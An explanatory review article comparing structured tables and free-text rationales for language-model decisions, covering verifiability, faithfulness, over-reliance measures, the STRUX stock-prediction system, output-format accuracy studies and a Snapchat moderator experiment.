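# Structured and Free-Text Explanations of Language-Model Decisions: What Helps People Review and Edit Them

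## What a reviewer needs from the explanation of a model's decision

Large language models, programs trained on very large amounts of text to generate more of it, are now used in decisions about insurance claims, social-media posts, investments and medical care. A model that recommends a decision can also produce an explanation of the reasons for it. The reviewer, the person who has to approve the decision, often has little besides this explanation and the original documents to judge it by. Explanations come in several formats, from plain paragraphs to tables and diagrams. Research on them belongs partly to explainable AI, which aims to make the behaviour of AI systems understandable, and partly to human-computer interaction, which studies how people use such systems.

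An invented case will serve to introduce the terms. A youth theatre asks a city arts fund for £40,000. The fund can pay in full, pay in part or refuse. A language model reads the application and the fund's guidelines, recommends refusal, and explains why:

> The theatre taught 120 young people last year, which is good evidence of demand, and the city council has promised £15,000 towards the project, which is a small point in its favour. The most serious problem is that staff pay takes up 45 per cent of the budget, and the fund's limit is 40 per cent. The theatre also submitted the report on its last grant four months late, which is a real concern. The fund should refuse the application because the budget breaks the limit on staff pay.

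The same content also fits in a table:

| Fact | For or against | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| The theatre taught 120 young people last year | For | ++ |
| The city council has promised £15,000 | For | + |
| Staff pay takes up 45% of the budget; the limit is 40% | Against | −−− |
| The report on the last grant came four months late | Against | −− |
| **Verdict:** refuse | | |
| **Justification:** the budget breaks the limit on staff pay | | |

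The paragraph is a free-text rationale, an explanation written by the model in ordinary prose. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021), a review of 65 datasets of explanations, distinguishes free text from highlights, which only mark the words of the input that support a prediction. The table is a structured explanation, which has labelled parts with fixed roles. Here the parts are facts, strengths, a verdict and a justification. Wiegreffe and Marasović point out that "structured" has no single agreed definition and that the parts are usually still written language. A fact's strength, shown by the plus and minus signs, is how much it counts for or against the decision.

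A chain of thought is step-by-step text that a model writes before its answer, whereas a rationale may be written after the verdict and so play no part in producing it. An argument graph is a diagram of statements connected by links that mean "supports" or "opposes". In a graph of the theatre's case, an "opposes" link would run from "staff pay is over the limit" to "pay the grant".

Both versions of the explanation contain the same mistake. They compare the £18,000 the theatre plans to spend on staff with the £40,000 it has asked for, which gives 45 per cent. But the fund's guideline applies to staff pay as a share of the whole project budget, which is £55,000 because it includes £15,000 from the council. Staff pay is 33 per cent of that budget, well inside the limit.

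### Checking, overruling and editing

To find the mistake, the reviewer has to check the explanation against its source, in this case the application and the guideline. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves an individual decision only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. In its clearest example, a program answers that a maze has a route to the exit and draws it. Anyone can trace the line and see whether it crosses a wall, which takes far less effort than solving the maze. By contrast, suppose a program wrongly classifies a film review as positive and highlights the enthusiastic phrases. Those phrases are in the review, but they aren't enough to verify the answer, because the review may go on to call the film terrible.

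The theatre's explanation falls between the two. A reviewer can check "45 per cent", but only after working out which figures it came from. If the model had written "£18,000 of £40,000", the check would take seconds. "Good evidence of demand" is a judgement that the reviewer can't confirm from any document in the file. Neither format helps much with a fact the model left out, because the reviewer would find it only by reading the application.

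Overruling the verdict is a separate task from finding an error in the explanation. A reviewer can replace "refuse" with "pay in part" without any explanation, given only authority and an opinion. A reviewer who has caught the false percentage still has to decide the case, because a model can be right for the wrong reason, as Fok and Weld note. If the theatre had also missed the application deadline, refusal would be correct even though the percentage was wrong.

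Editing the reasoning means correcting the percentage, striking out a fact or lowering a strength in the explanation itself, so the reviewer needs parts she can change separately. If she changes 45 to 33 in the paragraph, the figure is still described as the most serious problem in the next sentence and as the ground for refusal in the last, so she ends up rewriting most of the text. In the table she can delete one row, though she has to remember to check the justification underneath.

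### What happens after an edit

If the reviewer deletes the row, many systems would change only the record. The file would then describe the application correctly, but the decision would no longer follow from that description, and the theatre would get no money until someone overruled the refusal. A reviewer who thinks she has changed the decision is mistaken, though the corrected record is useful for an appeal or an audit.

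The software could instead send the edited table back to the model and have it write a new response. The model may then recommend payment, or it may recommend refusal because it now treats the late report as the most serious problem in the file. The reviewer has to run the model to find out which, and a second run might give a different result.

A fixed rule removes that uncertainty. Suppose the fund adds up the marks and pays in full for a total of three or more, pays in part for one or two, and refuses anything lower. The original table totals minus two. Without the row on staff pay, it totals plus one, and the theatre gets part of its grant. The reviewer can work this out before she changes the table. *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024) describes a more elaborate system based on this principle, in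 which a model supplies the arguments and a formal procedure derives the decision from them.

Lastly, an edit can change a rule that later cases share. If the reviewer adds "divide staff pay by the budget of the whole project" to the instructions that the model reads for every application, she doesn't have to catch the same error forty more times. But if she gets the instruction wrong, it can harm forty applicants whose cases she wasn't reviewing when she wrote it.

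The fixed rule provides contestability, meaning that a person can dispute part of an explanation and thereby change the decision in a predictable direction. *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (Leofante, Ayoobi et al., 2024) holds that a contestable system must revise its own decision-making when someone successfully raises a problem with it, so merely accepting complaints is not enough. The revision need not be an improvement. If the reviewer also deletes the reason about the late report, even though it is true, the total rises just as predictably to plus three and the theatre gets everything it asked for.

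### How experiments score a reviewer

To test whether a format helps, researchers commonly show people both right and wrong model answers and count their responses. The main measure is over-reliance, which means accepting the model's answer when it is wrong. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, stress that over-reliance is a behaviour, while trust is a state of mind. People who say they distrust the model may still accept its mistakes, perhaps because they are in a hurry. Under-reliance is the opposite failure, rejecting the model's answer when it is right. Error correction is a stricter measure than avoiding over-reliance, because the reviewer must both reject a wrong answer and choose the right one.

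Suppose the arts fund's reviewer checks ten applications. The model's verdict is right in seven and wrong in three. She accepts six of the right verdicts and rejects one. Of the wrong verdicts, she accepts one, corrects one, and replaces one with a different wrong verdict, choosing partial payment when the fund should have paid in full. The work takes her fifteen minutes.

| Measure | What it counts | Her score |
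|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | Wrong verdicts she accepts, out of all wrong verdicts | 1 of 3 (33%) |
| Under-reliance | Right verdicts she rejects, out of all right verdicts | 1 of 7 (14%) |
| Error correction | Wrong verdicts she replaces with the right one, out of all wrong verdicts | 1 of 3 (33%) |
| Time per case | Total time divided by the number of cases | 90 seconds |

*Graphionale* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formulas for over-reliance, under-reliance and error correction, but calls the first two "over-trust" and "under-trust". It also reports "appropriate trust", the share of all cases in which a person accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one. The reviewer does that in eight cases out of ten, but only seven of her final verdicts are correct, because she replaced one wrong answer with another. The model would also have scored seven without her. A colleague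 who accepted all ten answers within a minute would get seven right too, with over-reliance of 100 per cent and under-reliance of zero. The two people therefore have the same accuracy, and the colleague would look better if they were compared only on time per case.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 studies, gives a different formula for over-reliance. It counts only the cases in which a person abandoned a right initial decision for the model's wrong advice, and divides them by the number of cases in which the person and the model initially disagreed. Suppose the reviewer had written down her own verdict before seeing the model's, had disagreed with it in six cases, and had initially been right about the one wrong verdict she went on to accept. Her over-reliance would be one in six, or 17 per cent, which is half the previous figure for the same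 conduct. If she had made the model's mistake independently, this formula would not count the case at all, because she and the model would have agreed from the start. The better formula depends on the question, and a fund that wants to know how many of the model's errors get past its staff should use the earlier one.

When a reviewer sees only three wrong verdicts, accepting or rejecting one of them changes their over-reliance score by 33 percentage points. An individual score is therefore nearly meaningless, and experiments need many participants. They also need cases with a known right answer. Fok and Weld give the example of two identical loan applications for which the model makes the same prediction. If one borrower repays and the other defaults, accepting the model's advice counts as appropriate reliance in the first case and over-reliance in the second. Grant decisions involve many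 judgements that no later event will confirm or refute.

None of these measures tests whether the reviewer understood what was wrong. For example, she might overturn the theatre's refusal because she likes youth theatre. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, therefore also ask people to identify the faulty step. This is closer to what editing requires, because a reviewer has to find the faulty step before she can fix it.

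### Prose and tables

The best argument for prose is that reasons depend on one another. Suppose the council has signed nothing to confirm the £15,000 it promised. If the money comes, staff pay is 33 per cent of the project's budget and within the limit; if it doesn't, the budget shrinks to £40,000 and the figure is 45 per cent. Prose can explain this in one sentence. The table lists the council's promise and staff pay in separate rows, so a reviewer who strikes out the promise removes only one plus sign, when she should also change the row on staff pay. Adding up strengths assumes that each fact counts independently, which is often false.

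Exceptions are similarly hard to show in a table. For example, the fund itself may have agreed to a later date for the theatre's report. A writer can mention this in a subordinate clause. A table could list it as a new fact in favour, but that would treat permission to be late as a merit. (An argument graph handles this better, since the agreement can oppose the complaint about lateness without supporting the grant.) Uncertainty also tends to get lost in a table, where two minus signs might mean a moderate problem that certainly exists or a grave one that may not. Longer cells and footnotes can hold all this, but adding enough of them turns the table into prose.

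The argument for using a table is that prose lets a writer be vague. The phrase "a real concern" is vague about how heavily the model weighed a fact, but a reviewer who sees two minus signs can ask why there isn't just one. She can also compare the table with the application row by row, ticking what she has checked and disputing the rest. An empty column is easier to notice than a missing paragraph. In *STRUX*, Lu, Hu and colleagues (2024) claim more generally that long plain-text explanations can overwhelm users and that a table makes the facts easier to review and modify.

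Ibrahim and colleagues give another reason to be wary of fluent text, which is that models present fabricated content in the same confident language as fact, and people mistake polish for reliability. But the paper also lists structured responses among the features that make a model sound like an expert, so a neat grid may make a bad argument look better too. Experiments are needed to determine how these effects balance out.

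### Readable and faithful

The listed reasons may have had nothing to do with the refusal, although the discussion so far has assumed that they did. For example, the model might have seen past decisions in which the fund rejected most applications from the theatre's district, and refused this one because of its postcode. When asked for reasons, it could still write the same clear table. The reviewer could then correct the percentage and confirm every other row without discovering that the postcode was the reason for the refusal.

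Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation names what actually influenced the model's decision. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility so that an explanation can be convincing whether or not it is faithful, and whether or not the model was right. Structure does not make an explanation faithful, because the model generates "−−−" in the same way as it generates "the most serious problem", not by measuring its internal computation.

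Good decisions by reviewers also don't prove that an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. People would soon learn to reject answers with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights were unrelated to how the system reached its answers.

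Fok and Weld conclude that for a single decision faithfulness matters less than verifiability, and that seems right for checking and overruling. If the reviewer can establish that staff pay is within the limit, she can decide the theatre's case properly however the model reached its decision. But faithfulness matters for editing. If the model refused the application because of the postcode, it can refuse the corrected table too and give a new reason, and an instruction about staff pay will do nothing for the next applicant from the same district. The fund's adding-up rule solves half of the problem by guaranteeing that the marks determine the verdict, but the model may still have based the marks on the postcode.

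Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation will be perfectly faithful and prefer to ask how faithful it is, for which tasks and on which inputs. They also reject human judgement of an explanation's quality as a test of faithfulness, because people judge how plausible the explanation is. They describe another kind of test that alters the input. For example, one could remove the staff pay figures from the application and run the model again to see whether it still refuses.

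## STRUX: a table of weighted facts for and against a decision

The table in the theatre example follows the layout of STRUX, a system that uses tables like this to explain predictions of how a company's share price will move. Lu and colleagues released STRUX in October 2024 and published it in 2025 at NAACL, a conference on computational linguistics.

### From an earnings call to a verdict

Publicly traded US companies report their results every quarter, often in an earnings call, where executives give prepared speeches and then answer questions from financial analysts. The average transcript in this experiment is 10,187 tokens long. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

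GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, first reduces the earnings call to a table of about 40 facts. It takes three to five facts from each prepared speech and one to three from each answer, and it also receives the company's past earnings, revenue and share price. It skips everything the analysts said, so a point raised in an awkward question appears in the table only if the executive repeats it in the answer.

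A model then reads this table and writes the explanation. Its instructions are to pick the six to ten most relevant facts, with a balance of positive and negative ones, and on average it picks about nine. It marks each fact from + to +++ if it should push the share price up, or from − to −−− if it should push it down. The model then weighs these facts together, chooses Strongly Buy, Buy, Hold, Sell or Strongly Sell, and writes a paragraph justifying its choice.

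The paper's main example is Delta Air Lines' call about the third quarter of 2021:

| Fact | Strength |
|---|---|
| Delta made a pre-tax profit of $216 million, its first quarterly profit since the pandemic began | +++ |
| Revenue recovered to 66% of its 2019 level | +++ |
| Delta expects 80–100% of business travel to return by the end of next year | ++ |
| Fuel prices are rising, and Delta expects a modest loss in the fourth quarter | − |
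| **Verdict:** Sell | |

Under the arts fund's adding-up rule, this table would total plus seven and the fund would pay in full, but STRUX recommends selling. According to its justification, Delta "shows promising signs of recovery", but fuel prices and possible losses add significant risk. The whole case for selling therefore depends on the one fact with the weakest mark available.

The table lets a reviewer spot this mismatch in seconds. The justification alone reads smoothly and gives no hint that the model gave the fuel problem only one minus. But the reviewer still can't tell whether to correct the mark or the verdict.

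### Training on wrong verdicts

The justification for Delta begins "My reexamination has highlighted", which suggests how the mismatch arose. Lu and colleagues use a procedure called reflection to produce training data without paying people to label it. GPT-4o-mini gives a verdict, and the share price 30 days after the call determines whether it was right. If it was wrong, the model is given its earlier attempts and must look for flaws in its choice of facts, the strengths it assigned them and its reasoning. It must then give a verdict it hasn't tried before, without being told the correct one. The procedure allows up to four rounds.

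There are only five verdicts, so a model that followed these instructions would reach the right one by its fifth attempt even if it chose at random. (GPT-4o-mini sometimes repeated a rejected verdict, so it didn't always reach the right one.) A correct verdict after several rounds is therefore weak evidence that the accompanying facts and strengths are good. In 4.7 per cent of the training data, the model went from Buy to Hold to Strongly Buy to Sell before it was right, with the same table of 40 facts throughout. Delta's Sell looks like a product of this process, because the model had already been told that at least one other verdict was wrong and had to justify a new one.

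The training set contains 1,100 transcripts, 100 from each of 11 sectors. The researchers fine-tuned (further trained) Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, on the outputs that ended in a correct verdict. Each example was a fact table followed by a good explanation.

STRUX then adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from a score for its own outputs. A second model provides the score. It is trained on pairs of explanations of the same call, one with the right verdict and one with a wrong verdict from an earlier round. This training raises the probability that the right explanation beats the wrong one, σ(*r*(right) − *r*(wrong)), where *r* is the score and σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Llama then learns to write explanations that maximize the score minus a penalty for drifting too far from its fine-tuned version.

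Both stages sort explanations by whether the verdict was right, without checking that the strengths fit it. A table like Delta's would therefore count as a good example whenever the shares later fell by the right amount.

### Small gains in accuracy

The test used 587 transcripts from 2024, which the models could not have seen in training.

| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| STRUX, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 25.55% |
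| STRUX, fine-tuning only | 23.34% |
| DeLLMa | 22.35% |
| GPT-4o-mini, given the fact table | 20.27% |
| Random choice | 19.11% |
| GPT-4o-mini, given the full transcript | 17.21% |
| Llama 3 8B, given the fact table, without extra training | 16.70% |

The best version of STRUX got about 150 of the 587 cases right, and random choice would get about 112. With this many cases, the margin of error is roughly 3.5 percentage points either way, so STRUX probably does beat chance, but its 3.2-point lead over DeLLMa (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) could be luck. DeLLMa has higher recall, which is the share of the cases belonging to each verdict that a system identifies. Averaged over the five verdicts, its recall is 38.30 per cent, against 23.03 for STRUX.

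These are small gains on a task that may be close to impossible, and the models date from 2024, so the scores are a poor guide to how a current model would perform. They also don't show whether the table itself helps, because the untrained Llama and GPT-4o-mini received the same instructions as STRUX and so wrote the same kind of table. Training raised Llama's score from 16.70 to 25.55 per cent. To isolate the effect of the format, Lu and colleagues would have needed to train another copy of Llama to explain its verdicts in prose.

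### Eight facts for and one against

Lopsided tables like Delta's are normal. Lu and colleagues counted the facts the model picked in cases where reflection ended in a correct verdict. The last column of the table below adds up the average strengths, counting each plus or minus sign as one point.

| | One sign | Two signs | Three signs | All facts | Total strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable facts per transcript | 1.00 | 4.53 | 2.48 | 8.01 | 17.50 |
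| Adverse facts per transcript | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 1.10 | 1.85 |

The favourable side is about nine and a half times as strong as the adverse side, even though the instruction was to balance the two and the correct verdicts included Holds and Sells.

The facts in such a table come from executives, who like to sound optimistic. A reviewer therefore can't safely conclude from it that the company is in excellent shape, or that the model searched for bad news and found hardly any. Lu and colleagues blame the executives' optimism for how rarely the untrained models recommended selling, and suggest adding expert knowledge about risks to the fact tables.

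She could also mistake an ordinary table for a remarkable one. Delta's ratio of eight pluses to one minus is slightly worse than average, though it looks like an overwhelming case for buying. The strengths would be easier to interpret if the software showed the usual totals next to them. A single −−− might then deserve more attention than six rows of pluses, since the average transcript yields only 0.23 facts with that mark.

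### Reviewing and modifying the facts

Lu and colleagues claim that a table makes facts easier to review and modify, but they report no test of this claim with readers. The appendix contains only training settings, prompts and an extract from the Delta call.

The claim about review is plausible. Checking nine short facts takes less work than reading 10,000 tokens, and the $216 million profit is easy to confirm because Delta's chief executive gives the figure near the start of his speech. But the example doesn't show where each fact appears in the transcript, so the reviewer has to search for it. She also doesn't see the 31 or so facts that the model didn't select. If she suspects that the model left out bad news, she needs the full fact table, and she needs the transcript to find anything GPT-4o-mini left out of the table.

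The claim about modification is much weaker, because STRUX has no rule that turns strengths into a verdict. The model is told only to "combine and analyze" the facts. Suppose the reviewer learns that Delta has locked in a low fuel price, and she deletes the row with the minus sign. The table now contains eight pluses and a recommendation to sell, and the paper doesn't define what should happen next.

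She could delete the fact from the original table of 40 and run the model again. This could change the verdict, since the model reads that table, but the model would also pick and mark its facts again, so other rows might change too. Changing a strength is harder because the model writes the strengths and doesn't take them as input. Software could keep her edited rows and have the model continue from there, since it writes the facts and strengths before the verdict. Lu and colleagues test neither method, and both depend on the assumption that the listed facts influenced the model's verdict.

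DeLLMa does have an explicit rule, taken from classical decision theory. A farmer, for example, might ask it which fruit to plant. The model lists the unknown factors that matter, such as the weather, and rates possible values of each from "very likely" to "very unlikely". The program converts these ratings into probabilities. The model also ranks combinations of a choice and an outcome by how well they serve the farmer's goal, and a statistical procedure turns the rankings into utilities, numbers that measure how good each combination is. DeLLMa then recommends the choice with the highest expected utility:

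*EU*(choice) = Σ *P*(outcome) × *U*(outcome, choice)

Suppose apples have a utility of 10 in a wet year and 4 in a dry one, while pears have a utility of 6 in either. If the chance of a wet year is 60 per cent, apples score 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 = 7.6, and DeLLMa recommends apples. If a reviewer lowers that chance to 30 per cent, apples score 5.8 and the recommendation switches to pears. A real case has too many combinations to work out by hand, and DeLLMa, like the arts fund's rule, treats the factors as independent. Still, editing a probability has a defined effect, as it does in systems that compute a decision from an argument graph.

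### Long prose and tired readers

Lu and colleagues also don't test their claim that long prose overwhelms users, though they cite other papers for it. *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) gives a theoretical basis for the claim, drawing on research on cognitive load, the mental effort a task demands. The paper argues that readers of a long, unstructured chain of thought have to organise the text in their heads while also judging whether it is correct, and that separate modules would spare them the organising.

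In a small preparatory study for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), participants who looked for errors in chains of thought said the chains were too long, repetitive and badly organised. They also struggled to follow reasoning that went back to correct earlier steps.

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, showed 100 people five questions with answers and one of four kinds of explanation, with 25 people in each group. One group read raw chains of thought from DeepSeek R1, a model that reasons at length before answering. Another read summaries of these chains, a third read explanations written afterwards, and the last read short traces that a program had built from the relevant facts. On a five-point scale of mental demand, participants rated the raw chains 4.65, the summaries 2.87, the explanations written afterwards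 2.92 and the program's traces 2.31. They also rated the raw chains the least comprehensible.

This shows that raw chains of thought are tiring to read, but not that a table is better than prose. The summaries and explanations were also prose, and they removed most of the burden. A well-edited paragraph might serve a reviewer of the Delta verdict as well as STRUX's rows. The participants also only rated what they read. Nobody asked them to find mistakes, and a summary that is pleasant to read may leave out the step that was wrong.

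### What a fixed format does to the answer

Requiring a structured explanation could lead a model to make worse decisions. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) began the dispute over this by comparing ordinary prose with formats such as JSON, which puts each piece of information in a labelled field for software to read. With the set formats, accuracy often fell on reasoning tasks such as arithmetic word problems. GPT-4o-mini solved 94.57 per cent of these in prose and 87.17 per cent in a set format. On classification tasks, such as choosing one of 49 diagnoses, the strictest JSON setting often did as well as prose or better.

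Part of the damage came from the order of the fields. On one task, GPT-3.5 Turbo put its answer before its reasons in every response under that setting, so the reasoning could not inform the answer. STRUX avoids this by asking for the facts and their strengths before the decision.

Newer models often handle requests for structured output better. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested ten models on mathematics, science and logic puzzles. All six open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lost accuracy on average. Markdown, a light notation for headings and lists, is the tested format closest to STRUX's labelled lines. Just asking for it lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy by 3.7 to 5.8 percentage points, depending on the test. Three of the four commercial models lost no accuracy on average when asked for structure, and some of their scores rose.

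Researchers disagree about what causes the loss. A developer can ask for a format in the instructions, or enforce it by blocking every token that would break it. Lee and colleagues attribute most of the loss to the instructions. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the reverse for three models on easier arithmetic. Asking for JSON lowered their scores only a little, while enforcing it lowered them by between 1.2 points (Qwen3-8B) and 25.3 points (Llama 3.1 8B).

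Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, argue that enforcing the output format does no harm in a fair comparison, where both sides have the same instructions and expected format. Suppose a model gives the correct verdict, Sell, a probability of 50 per cent, Buy 30 per cent, and invalid answers such as "sell half" 20 per cent. Blocking the invalid answers raises Sell to 50/80, or 62.5 per cent. In general, blocking divides the probability of the right answer by a number no greater than one, so that probability can't fall. The proof assumes that the right answer is on the permitted list and that the reasoning before it is unchanged. It therefore applies well to STRUX's five verdicts but doesn't cover a form that changes how the model weighs the facts.

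The difficulty of the task also matters. In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) gave models hard competition math problems and asked for step-by-step prose, JSON with many fields, or prose that covered the same points as the JSON.

| Model | Step-by-step prose | Prose with the same points as the JSON | JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
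| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

Haiku's collapse is partly due to the length limit, which cut off many of its JSON answers. Lee and colleagues found no loss for the same model on a broader set of mathematics problems. GPT-4o-mini's loss persisted with a limit four times as large, which is a concern for STRUX because GPT-4o-mini wrote all of its training examples. Fan found no significant loss for any model on easy arithmetic. But even Opus 4.7, a much stronger model, fell from 96.2 to 91.0 per cent on a harder mathematics competition, a difference of seven answers out of 133.

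Most of this evidence comes from problems with a single provable answer, and weighing up an earnings call or a grant application is a different kind of task. Even so, a reviewer should not take a complete form as a sign of a careful decision. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) tested 21 models on filling in fields from source material. Every model produced valid JSON more than 84 per cent of the time, but none got more than 80.4 per cent of the values right. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) warns that small models are especially prone to giving a wrong answer in a valid format.

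The best-supported remedy is to let the model reason freely before it fills in the form. In Fan's experiment, this recovered 80 per cent of Haiku's loss and 87 per cent of GPT-4o-mini's. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) reports that writing a free-form draft first raised one very small model's score on arithmetic problems in strict JSON from 15.24 to 39.0 per cent.

The drawback of this remedy for a reviewer is that if the model decides on Sell in its free reasoning and then fills in a table, changing −− to − in that table doesn't change the reasoning that produced the verdict.

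## Tagged posts and policy paragraphs: an experiment with Snapchat moderators

Lu and colleagues report no test of STRUX with readers, but another study tested a simpler kind of structured explanation with professional moderators. In *Explainability and Hate Speech*, Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) asked 25 moderators at Snapchat to judge posts with and without explanations. Moderators decide whether posts break the platform's rules. Software removes posts it flags with high confidence, and moderators judge the rest, including those that users report or appeal.

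### One post in three forms

The moderators saw some posts alone, some with a paragraph of policy, and some with tags on the offending words. One of the paper's examples, which is mild by the standards of the data, would look roughly like this:

| Setting | Post | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Post alone | Immigrants are parasites | None |
| Policy paragraph | Immigrants are parasites | Hate speech: content that dehumanises people because of a protected characteristic, for example by comparing them to insects |
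| Tags | **Immigrants** **are parasites** | "Immigrants": target, protected characteristic. "are parasites": dehumanising comparison |

The paragraph here paraphrases a public policy because Snapchat's internal rules are confidential. Every post that breaks a given rule gets the same paragraph, so software only has to sort posts into categories to supply it. Tags are specific to each post. Unlike STRUX's table, they also mark the evidence where it appears in the post.

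The tags come from *Explainable Abuse Detection as Intent Classification and Slot Filling* (Calabrese, Ross and Lapata, 2022), which splits a hate-speech policy into rules and each rule into roles. The rule on dehumanisation has three roles: a target, a protected characteristic and a dehumanising comparison. A post breaks the rule only if it fills all three. "Artists are parasites" is an insult but not hate speech, because the policy doesn't protect professions. Another tag, negative stance, marks words that reject an insult. It cancels the violation, so "It's nonsense to say that Polish people are nasty" is acceptable.

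In the 2022 system, a fixed rule derives the verdict from the tags, much as the arts fund derives its decision from the marks. If a reviewer removed the protected-characteristic tag from "Immigrants", the verdict would predictably change to "no violation". The Snapchat experiment did not use this property, since moderators only had to say whether each post broke the policy.

### Human tags with planted errors

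The posts came from PLEAD, the dataset of 3,535 posts that accompanied the 2022 system. Most of its innocent posts are easy to confuse with hate speech because people wrote them to fool a classifier. Crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay, had marked the words that filled each role.

Calabrese and colleagues used these human tags because the best model available had a production F1 score of only 52.96 per cent. This score compares the pieces of a model's explanation, such as a role and the words that fill it, with the pieces of a human one. Suppose a model produces three pieces, and two of them match a human explanation that has four. Its precision is 2/3, its recall is 2/4, and

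*F1* = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 57%

The researchers argued that a model with so many wrong explanations would prevent them from measuring how useful correct ones are. Although the model scored 53 per cent, it reproduced the whole human explanation for only 13.88 per cent of posts, so the score is not the share of explanations that were right. A complete match is a strict standard, though, because people also disagree about which words to mark. On innocent posts, crowdworkers' complete explanations matched each other only 21.59 per cent of the time.

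A flawless set of explanations would have been unrealistic, so the researchers planted errors. The 800 posts in each setting consisted of:

- 640 posts that broke the policy, with correct explanations where the setting included them;
- 80 posts that broke the policy, with wrong explanations;
- 80 innocent posts, presented as violations.

To make a permitted post appear to violate the policy, the researchers added a false tag, such as one marking "Artists" as a protected characteristic, or deleted the tag for negative stance. For the posts that did violate the policy but were given wrong explanations, they removed one correct tag and added a false one, so that the tags still indicated a violation. They then edited the errors by hand to make them plausible, because they feared that moderators would ignore all the explanations after seeing a few absurd ones.

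Each moderator judged 2,400 posts, 800 per setting, and never saw the same post twice. The researchers varied the order of the settings and rotated the three groups of posts among them. They instructed the moderators to judge the post, not the explanation, and told them that the platform was recording their times. None of the moderators was a new hire.

### Seven per cent faster

The moderators took 18.14 seconds per post on average. Individual averages with the post alone ranged from 6.58 to 45.03 seconds, so a simple comparison of totals would have given slow readers a large influence. Calabrese and colleagues instead fitted a model of this form:

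*time* = moderator's own baseline + *b* × length of post + *c* × explanation

Here "explanation" is 1 if the moderator saw one and 0 otherwise, so *c* is the average effect of showing it. For tags, *c* was −1.34 seconds, a reduction of 7.4 per cent. For the policy paragraph, it was 0.02 seconds, indistinguishable from zero. Both estimates have a margin of about ±0.6 seconds, so the true reduction from tags is probably between 0.7 and 2 seconds. This range may be too narrow for predicting how other moderators would respond, because the model assumes that tags have the same effect on everyone.

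Over eight hours of continuous judging, a saving of 7.4 per cent is about 35 minutes. Its value to a platform depends on how many posts still go to human moderators. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* (2026) reports that language models have taken over about half of Meta's human moderation requests. If the remaining posts are harder than average, the 2024 result may not apply to them.

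Neither kind of explanation changed accuracy significantly. But accuracy is a limited measure here, because a moderator who answered "violation" every time would have scored 90 per cent. Moderators who saw only the post scored between 73.13 and 92.13 per cent. The labels are also questionable, since they came from crowdworkers, while the platform treats its moderators' own decisions as the standard.

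The 80 innocent posts are a better test of over-reliance. The researchers checked these posts and the 80 posts with wrong explanations separately, and again found no significant change. This is reassuring, since people who work faster might be checking less. But the 25 moderators made only about 2,000 judgements of innocent posts in each setting, so the test could miss a change of two or three percentage points. The researchers also didn't ask the moderators to point out the false tags, so the experiment doesn't measure whether they noticed them. The experiment by Zhou and colleagues does measure this for faulty steps.

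### The order of the settings

The average hides large differences between moderators:

| Compared with the post alone | Significantly faster | No significant change | Significantly slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy paragraph | 20% | 52% | 28% |
| Tags | 36% | 52% | 12% |

The three moderators (12 per cent) who were slower with tags had all started the experiment with them. One later reported ignoring the explanations entirely. Practice probably accounts for much of the slowdown. Almost half of the moderators said that the posts differed from their usual work, for instance in slang and topics, so they would have needed time to adjust in whichever setting came first. Someone who began with tags would therefore look slower with them even if the tags had helped.

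Conversely, a moderator who reached the tags last had already practised on 1,600 posts, and would look faster with tags even if they were useless. The researchers scored each moderator −1 for slower, 0 for no change and 1 for faster, and this score correlated with the round in which the tags appeared (0.66). The percentages in the table are therefore a poor estimate of how many people tags help or hinder.

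The average saving of 1.34 seconds with tags is more trustworthy because each setting came first for eight or nine moderators. Tags came first for nine, which if anything put them at a slight disadvantage, and two of those nine still sped up significantly. The policy paragraph was rotated in almost the same way and saved no time, so practice alone is unlikely to explain the saving with tags.

In a survey afterwards, 84 per cent of the moderators preferred the tags and 8 per cent preferred the paragraph. Sixty per cent said they had used the tags consistently, compared with 8 per cent for the paragraph. Most had consulted the paragraph only when in doubt. Moderators complained that some tags were wrong and that they sometimes still had to read the whole post for context.

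### The missing paragraph

The prose in this experiment was a stock paragraph that experienced moderators already knew, so the result doesn't show that structure beats prose in general. The moderators never saw a free-text rationale written for the post, such as "This calls immigrants parasites, which dehumanises people because of their immigration status." They also never saw highlights without roles, so the saving might come just from directing their eyes to the right words.

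An earlier experiment, *BiasX* (Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues, 2023), did use prose written for each post. It had 454 crowdworkers judge 30 posts, 20 of them deliberately hard. Some participants saw no explanation. Others saw the name of the group under attack, an explanation by GPT-3.5 (an older OpenAI model), or one written by the researchers. The GPT-3.5 and researcher-written explanations stated the stereotype that a post implied, or why an apparently offensive post was harmless.

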